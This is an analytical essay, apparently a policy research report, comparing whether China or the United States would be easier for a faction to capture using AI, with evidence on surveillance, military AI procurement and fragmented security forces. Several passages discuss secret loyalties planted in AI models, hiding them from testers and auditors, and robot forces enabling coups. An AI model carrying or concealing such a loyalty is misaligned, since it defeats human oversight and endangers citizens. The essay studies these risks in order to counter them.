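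Surveillance technology helped China identify and punish almost 900,000 officials in 2024, nearly five times as many as in 2012, according to an Associated Press investigation by Kang (2025). The company Landasoft sold discipline inspectors software that mapped an official's relatives and associates. Its systems could also flag a man and a woman who booked the same hotel room. But the national total does not show how many cases began with software rather than with an informer, an audit or a confession.

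Kang also found officials using surveillance against one another. China's former top security official had wiretapped political opponents, and a former vice minister of state security had helped leak sex tapes of a rival. Better tools for watching officials would have made both men more dangerous.

### Watching police and soldiers

Much less public evidence exists about the monitoring of people who carry guns. The 2019 report on Zero Trust mentions a cloud system in Guizhou province that tracked every police officer's movements and current status. The system could reveal that a unit had left its district, but not why.

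The most useful evidence about the army comes from its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. Another was for a way to score personnel by the number and severity of dangerous websites they had registered on. Other requests covered recovering deleted data from phones and searching payment records for signs of gambling, which can leave a soldier open to blackmail.

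Probasco and colleagues think the army may want some of these tools to find threats among its own soldiers, but the requests often leave the targets unclear. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for experiments. The requests also do not show that the army received working systems or kept using them.

Disloyalty is harder to detect than gambling because very few soldiers are plotting anything. China's army and armed police have roughly 2.5 million members. Software that cleared 99.9 percent of loyal people would still wrongly flag about 2,500, probably far more than the number of real plotters. A leader who dismissed everyone flagged would lose many capable officers and frighten the rest, as Xi's purges may already have done.

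### What the police use AI for

*AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI "deeply embedded" in Chinese public security and a main driver of the country's growing safety. It reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025. That fall could have other causes, and police also lower the figure when they persuade victims to withdraw their reports.

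In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found more modest uses. Police were testing DeepSeek to combine case files, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Most of these projects were pilots, and local bureaus still relied on large numbers of staff. Cheung and Lau also say police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents, but their source is a 2024 book, which is too early to be good evidence about a model that spread in 2025. Police use has probably grown since then.

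Plans go much further. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that would warn police as soon as an incident began to develop, then learn from footage of any incident it missed. Other Chinese institutions have proposed giving AI data from street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, warns that agencies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate what such systems can do, and that actual use varies by region.

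### One network or many?

Beijing has tried for years to connect the country's police data. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) described continuing attempts to link surveillance systems across the country through the Golden Shield, the main national police network. *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters* (netaskari) reports that the authorities began a "smart policing" drive that same year to get the "notoriously fragmented" provincial police bureaus to combine their data.

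China's internal security forces remain fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study from late November, conclude that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". AI may let Beijing see more of what a county police chief is doing, but under dual leadership the chief still depends on local leaders.

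Local governments also choose and build many of the systems. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that they play a "pivotal role" in carrying out China's AI policies and experimenting with new ones, and that technology companies increasingly help regulate AI alongside them. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization* (2023), by the state-run think tank CAICT, listed more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed. The Cyberspace Administration of China's national *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (October 2025) did not recommend any particular model or supplier.

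Leaked documents from Chinese surveillance companies support the same conclusion. In *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, Schneier quotes an analysis that describes companies marketing their systems, adapting them to different clients and even reusing equipment left behind by competitors. The analysis rejects the idea of a single master plan.

Most Chinese policing therefore does not run on one central AI system, and a faction that captured the police ministry would not automatically control the software in every county. But local systems are starting to join up. According to ASPI, a "City Brain" in Pudong, a Shanghai district with more than five million people, combines surveillance data from lower-level centres and helps to direct the police response. Probasco and colleagues found an army request for visitor terminals that could exchange information with the police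 ministry's mobile network in real time.

Fragmentation also does little to protect someone Beijing is determined to find. After Li Chuanliang, a retired vice mayor, fled abroad and criticised the party, the authorities identified and detained more than 40 of his friends, relatives and associates. Kang reports that the authorities traced some of these people by using face recognition to find their taxi drivers. A security chief could do the same to a rival's family without a perfectly unified national system.

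### Command of the army and armed police

The armed forces are already more unified than the police. In April 2024 China disbanded its Strategic Support Force and put three new arms, for space, cyber operations and information support, directly under the Central Military Commission, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025). The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* treats the creation of the Information Support Force as a sign that China increasingly regards data as a military resource. Placing these arms directly under the commission suits a leader who controls it, but also leaves a faction at the top with fewer organisations to win over.

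The army buys much of its AI from private companies. Cheung and Lau found that such firms had won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company whose machines mainly use Huawei chips. Dozens of procurement notices over six months named DeepSeek, a tiny share on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. If the army standardised on one model, a hidden flaw in it could make many systems fail together.

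Some requests concern command, including one that Probasco and colleagues found for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. They suggest that the army is particularly interested in AI advice because it distrusts its own officers' decisions. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi is casting doubt on the army newspaper's longstanding assurances to commanders. A leader who needed fewer commanders would have a smaller delegation problem, but would depend more on whoever built and ran the machines.

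The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* says that outsiders cannot accurately measure the use of AI across China's forces, and puts AI command of battles on a "distant" horizon. Even less is public about which AI tools the armed police's commanders use or who supplies those tools. The armed police may share some of the army's systems, because they have answered only to the commission since 2018.

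### Xi, a security chief and an engineer

AI has probably made Xi safer on balance so far. Inspectors already use it to investigate officials, while most police data remain divided and people still command the troops. But the documented successes mainly involve bribery and lower-ranking officials, and no public evidence shows that AI exposed any of the generals Xi has purged. AI might not have stopped the arrests of October 1976 either, because the head of the leaders' guards was in the plot and could have switched off or ignored an AI warning.

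A security chief could gain more from AI than Xi does, because the chief would see reports about rivals first and could decide which ones reached Xi. The police, state security, discipline inspectors and army now have separate chains of command and at least partly separate data, so each can report on the others. This protects Xi much as counterbalancing does. Merging their databases would make it easier to spot a plot that crossed several agencies, but would also give enormous power to whoever ran the merged system. Zhang Shengmin's career shows how far someone who investigates colleagues can rise.

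Insiders have already stolen secrets from these systems. The Associated Press (2025) verified thousands of pages of classified government blueprints that a whistleblower had taken out of China, including plans for the Golden Shield. Kang obtained leaked emails and a copy of Landasoft's software. An engineer who could also alter records might remove a plotter from a watchlist or invent suspicious payments to a loyal general. No engineer is publicly known to have done this for a faction.

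DeepSeek's openness limits what insiders at the company can do, because an agency that runs its own copy does not have to let the company change it or switch it off. But a secret loyalty built into the model before its release would be in every copy, and the engineers who adapt it for the army could add one of their own.

An engineer still has no authority over soldiers. A commander who received a strange order in Xi's name could call Beijing to check it, and might refuse to act until someone answered. Machines that carried out orders directly would remove that check unless their designers built in another, such as approval from two separate offices. China has not published who can issue or change orders in its military networks, whether anyone independently records those changes, or whether its surveillance systems cover its leaders.

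## Which structure could a faction using AI capture more easily?

The view that China would be easier to capture rests on premises about both countries that are only partly true. In this view, a faction in China would have to take over only one hierarchy, while a faction in the United States would have to take over thousands of separate bodies.

### The argument that China is easier

1. A few orders from the top are enough to move China's forces.
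2. People lower down obey whoever holds the top posts.
3. A faction can displace the people who hold those posts now.

If all of this is true, a small group could capture the whole country by capturing a few offices in Beijing.

A few orders are enough to move China's army, armed police and state security bureaus. But a new leader would have to reach the ordinary police through local party committees. This would matter little on the first night but much more in the following weeks.

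The arrests of October 1976 give some support to the claim that people obey whoever is at the top. The army and the provinces accepted the new leaders within about a week. But Hua Guofeng was already premier and Mao was dead, so officials had no living leader to rally to instead. If Xi Jinping were alive and able to speak, or if two rivals both issued orders in his name, a general who wanted to obey whoever was at the top would not know who that was. Officers would then watch one another, as Singh describes, and the result would be hard to predict.

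The weakest premise is that a faction can displace Xi. The habit of obeying whoever holds the top posts would help a faction once it took them, but it protects Xi while he holds them. His purge of the commission met no visible resistance, and a plotter would have to win over or deceive several bodies with separate reporting channels. A faction's best opportunity would probably come if Xi died or became too ill to rule.

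### The argument that America is harder

1. The police, the National Guard and the election offices are independent of Washington and of one another.
2. A faction needs their cooperation.
3. Enough of them will refuse.

American police departments and National Guard units have legal independence, but state governments have great power over local agencies, a president can sometimes federalize the Guard, and shared databases connect police departments. The regular military is not dispersed in this way.

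A faction would need many of these bodies to police the large cities for months or to falsify an election, but not to arrest a few opponents or keep a defeated president inside the White House. So far, AI has reduced the need for local police to find people more than the need for them to make arrests.

The premise that enough officials would refuse to help is the hardest to judge. Enough refused to help overturn the 2020 presidential election, but in a closer election a faction would have needed fewer accomplices. The rapid growth of ICE's agreements with local police shows that money and friendly governors can get many separate agencies to cooperate fairly quickly. Congress authorised that programme, however, so joining it does not mean that an agency would help anyone seize power.

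### Reaching the top and getting obeyed

The two arguments concern different stages of a seizure, which a simple formula can combine:

chance of capture = chance of reaching the top × chance that the bodies below comply

Suppose, for illustration, that the security forces a faction needs would obey unlawful orders from the top 90 percent of the time in China and 30 percent of the time in the United States. A sitting leader is already at the top, so those percentages are also the leader's chances of capturing the forces in each country.

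The comparison changes for a faction that must first displace the leader. If it has a one in ten chance of doing so in Washington and a one in thirty chance in Beijing, its overall chance of success is 3 percent in both. In this example, America would be easier for an outside faction to capture if Xi were more than three times as hard to displace as an American president. Nobody has measured these chances, but the example shows why a single ranking of the two countries can mislead.

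If AI systems that follow the orders of whoever holds the top post did all the work of government and policing, compliance with those orders would approach 100 percent in both countries. The country with the better-guarded leader would then be harder for outsiders to capture. The dispersion of American forces would still provide some protection only if governors and mayors ran their own AI systems that a president could not control.

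### Three factions in two countries

| Faction | Who must comply | Whom it can bypass | Who would resist, and with what | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American president's circle | Federal agents, and either troops or officials in a few close states | Most local police | Courts, governors, state prosecutors and election officials, with lawsuits and refusals | Replaces federal staff who might refuse or leak |
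| Xi's circle | Party committees, commanders and inspectors, who already take its orders | Courts and the legislature | Senior party figures and generals, through private agreement | Makes the leader less dependent on them |
| American commanders | Units near Washington, then most of the military | Governors and police at first | Other units, Congress and governors, with troops and public refusal | Could replace soldiers who would refuse |
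| Chinese commanders | The leader's guards, the Beijing garrison and the commission's staff | Provinces and ordinary police at first | Rival units, commissars and inspectors | Exposes plots, but may reduce the accomplices they need |
| American AI insiders | Colleagues who train and test the systems, and military buyers | Commanders, if machines have replaced troops | Rival companies, auditors and the government | Makes the attempt possible |
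| Chinese AI insiders | The same, plus officials who adapt models for the state | Commanders, if machines have replaced troops | The party, the police and rival suppliers | Makes the attempt possible |

An American president could openly ask for loyal military AI, arguing that it should obey the commander-in-chief as drones and missiles always have. Tom Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that this avoids the main technical problem of a secret loyalty, which is keeping it hidden. He thinks it would violate the intention of the Constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it. He expects such a president to show no more force than necessary, for example by using robots to send protesters home when soldiers would have refused. State prosecutors and election officials could still refuse to cooperate, but they could not stop the robots.

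Xi's circle has little power left to seize. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and the party leadership never had a formal limit, so Xi can stay in power for life without breaking a rule. But he still depends on generals, guards and officials who could act together against him. AI could end that dependence without anything that looked like a coup. Senior party members are best placed to object, but they would have to find one another without alerting the inspectors who watch them.

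**American commanders** would have troops but no claim to rule. Davidson says that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. According to Singh, that expectation matters as much as the soldiers' own opposition, but machines could remove this protection. Davidson doubts that admirals would be best placed to exploit the machines, and suggests that the people who buy military AI and set up its software would have a better chance. A plot might therefore begin in a procurement office, where no one would expect a coup to start.

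China's leadership has prepared for a coup by its commanders. A general would probably need the support of the leader's own guards, as Hua did in 1976, and the purges have made it dangerous even to sound out a colleague. But a single hierarchy can still be slow to respond to an armed challenge. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, and it got most of the way there before he called it off. AI surveillance might detect a Chinese plot earlier, unless the security chief who received the warnings was behind it.

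**Insiders at an American AI company** have the most access to advanced systems but also the most technical work to do. They would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them from colleagues, customers and outside testers. Davidson notes that if a copy of the model survived, someone with a better test might find the loyalty five years later. The team that shaped the model's behaviour might need help from the team that looks for hidden behaviour, or at least access to its tests. The loyalty would also have to spread from a general model to hundreds of specialised systems that control different weapons, while military contractors reviewed the designs. If the company could hide a loyalty in its AI, it would also have some reason to fear that the AI had other hidden goals.

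**Insiders at a Chinese AI company** would face most of the same technical problems, and their government could detain them with fewer legal obstacles. The army buys AI from many private firms, so a loyalty hidden in one firm's AI might reach only part of the army. But many of these firms adapt the same few models, so a loyalty planted early in one of those models could spread to forces that answer to a single commission, with none commanded by governors. The faction would still have to hide the loyalty from the engineers who adapted the model.

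### Taking the capital

A sitting leader already holds the capital, so this stage matters only for the other factions. Neither capital is clearly easier to seize. Beijing relies on guards, separate reporting channels and constant monitoring, all designed to guard against plots. Washington relies more on officers expecting one another to obey the law, and no military coup has ever tested that expectation.

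AI would probably weaken the American protection sooner than the Chinese one. Robots that replaced American soldiers would have no expectations about their colleagues unless designers built in an equivalent safeguard, such as a rule against attacking the government. China's leaders could automate much of the army and still keep human guards at Zhongnanhai, but those guards could protect a leader only from a force they were able to fight, not from an army of hostile machines.

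### Holding the country

Any faction without a large robot force would probably find the United States harder to hold than China. A group that took Washington would still have to deal with fifty governors, many of whom would have lawful reasons to refuse its orders. A group that took over the Chinese party's leadership would inherit the power to appoint provincial leaders, so it would not face a rival government in every province.

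Even a successful military government needs help from civilians. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power faced such wide dissatisfaction that they eventually handed it back to a more democratic government. AI workers would weaken this kind of pressure. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson adds that more limited AI might be enough to start a coup but not to finish it, because the regular military could later retake control. Such a plot would probably need another source of legitimacy, such as a president who supported it and told the military not to intervene.

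That condition favours a sitting leader over the other factions in both countries. It also means that AI can help a plot early on and dispersion can still hinder it later. A president might use AI to punish opponents in the first week, but six months later the states might still control the police and the next election.

### Lasting

Dictators have always had to share some power with the people who keep them in office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could end this dependence by building a completely loyal military and police force of drones and robots that could put down any uprising. Xi could build such a force without first seizing power. An American faction would have to survive or control a congressional election every two years, unless it had already made elections meaningless.

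Elections might also survive but lose much of their importance. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, argues in an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Courts and legislatures developed over centuries to check people who work at human speed, and may not be able to check a vast AI workforce. If she is right, American security forces could remain formally dispersed while a small group made most of the important decisions.

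*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make autocracies less secure in the long run. It says that strong states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which an AI agent can only simulate, and that autonomous agents might break the law or act against the regime. Automation could also leave more citizens unemployed and resentful. The warning about control is serious, because a ruler who replaced soldiers with unreliable machines would have nobody left to stop the machines. But a ruler does not need robots to feel honour if they reliably follow orders. Resentful citizens would also be less dangerous to a ruler whose machines could replace both workers and police.

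Too much loyalty could also weaken a ruler. Autocrats often make bad decisions because people are afraid to correct them, and Davidson thinks honest AI advisers could reduce that problem. However, an adviser built to please the ruler might agree with whatever the ruler last said. Loyalty to one person also becomes a problem when that person dies. If a robot army obeyed only Xi, its loyalty would not settle who should command it after his death, and the people with access to its software might decide.

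### What has been published on democracies and autocracies

There seems to be no published estimate comparing the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power in the United States and China. Davidson has come closest to discussing both, but he gives a number only for the United States.

He told AXRP that fairly autocratic countries such as China and Russia are "at very large risk of an executive coup", his term for a self-coup. In his view, their leaders have completed "the first half or more" of the process and could use their power to put loyal AI throughout the state. He said this sometimes feels hopeless to him, and that in China the result might only cement the existing system. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said people who want illegitimate power will find it easier to get in non-democracies, which are "less politically robust".

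These remarks support the view that a sitting leader could seize power more easily in China. They are weaker evidence that generals or company insiders could, because Xi could use the same strong position that would help him complete a seizure to stop them.

For the United States, Davidson put the risk at about 10 percent in both interviews, and told AXRP that the figure was "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a probability of roughly 40 percent each, which would give 16 percent, and rounded loosely. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a president and a company are separate threats. If each carried an independent risk of 10 percent, the chance of at least one success would be 19 percent. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said the 10 percent covered 30 years and guessed that the risk without AI would be about 2 percent. These estimates are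 most useful for showing how much of his concern comes from AI.

The historical record favours democracies. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. He does not expect this record to be a reliable guide if AI gives militaries new weaknesses. Forethought also warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup in an established democracy. Mature democracies have usually had wealth, strong institutions and law-abiding officers as well as elections, so it is hard to know which of these protected them, or whether that protection would survive AI.

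The closest study to a direct comparison covers surveillance rather than coups. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced how six AI systems came into use in six countries, from the original idea to procurement, testing and oversight. They found no clear pattern by type of government in the features that help authoritarian rule, though they had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies.

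Of the six cases, Flock's licence-plate network was the most fragmented, while China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang use to combine data on the region's Uyghur minority, was among the most centralised. Few people had the power to veto or limit the Chinese system. Flock's network had many users, but no one was clearly responsible for abuses, and its spread across many cities made it hard to dismantle. The Xinjiang platform also shows that repression does not require very advanced AI. It gathered data with sophisticated cameras, but according to investigative reports, its rules for selecting people to detain were simple.

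Sania and colleagues gathered most of their evidence in July and August 2025, a year before American cities began dropping Flock in large numbers. Those cities could leave Flock's fragmented network without the national government's permission, which no county in Xinjiang could do, but the network as a whole may still be growing. The study weakens the assumption that fragmented control alone makes a surveillance tool safe, but it did not examine what might counteract these systems or measure the risk of a seizure of power.

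### Does control of AI matter more than either structure?

Some writers think the differences between the two countries' security forces will soon stop mattering. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controlled artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could subvert any political or military authority. A group with that power would not need to persuade sheriffs in Ohio or generals in Beijing, so the structure that mattered would be the one that determined who could give the AI instructions.

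Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company leader who secretly diverted 1 percent of the company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million very able people plotting to seize power. In the AXRP interview, he imagined a group setting up automated factories, perhaps as part of a military research project, and building weapons that never enter the official armed forces. He considered this possible if the more extreme claims about superintelligence are true. Otherwise, he said, it is unclear whether exclusive access to AI would be enough.

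One reply is that such a faction would need to have, all at once, a large lead over every rival, control that its colleagues could not take away, and enough time to turn plans into factories and weapons. Until then, a government could still send police to the company's offices or cut off its electricity.

State structure also affects who gets control of the AI. An American president who wanted to take over an AI company might have to fight Congress, the courts and the company itself. China's leaders would face fewer obstacles, so in China the person who controls the state is also likely to control the most advanced AI. The United States could more easily end up with a struggle between a president and a company, each with part of what a seizure would require. That division protects against a seizure unless the two form an alliance.

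Davidson proposes dispersing control over the AI systems and robots themselves. He thinks two AI companies could provide much of the benefit of dispersion, because each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties. One company's AI might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. He also suggests putting different people in command of different groups of robots, so that the head of the chain of command could not order them all directly.

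This would make a secret plot by one company's insiders much harder. It would do less to stop a president or party leader who bought both systems and openly required them to obey the same person. To stop such a leader, officials with the power to refuse orders would have to control some of the machines, or at least their off switches. American law already gives governors and mayors that kind of independent control of their police, but it has not settled whether they would have it over a robot force. No Chinese official has that kind of control over the army.
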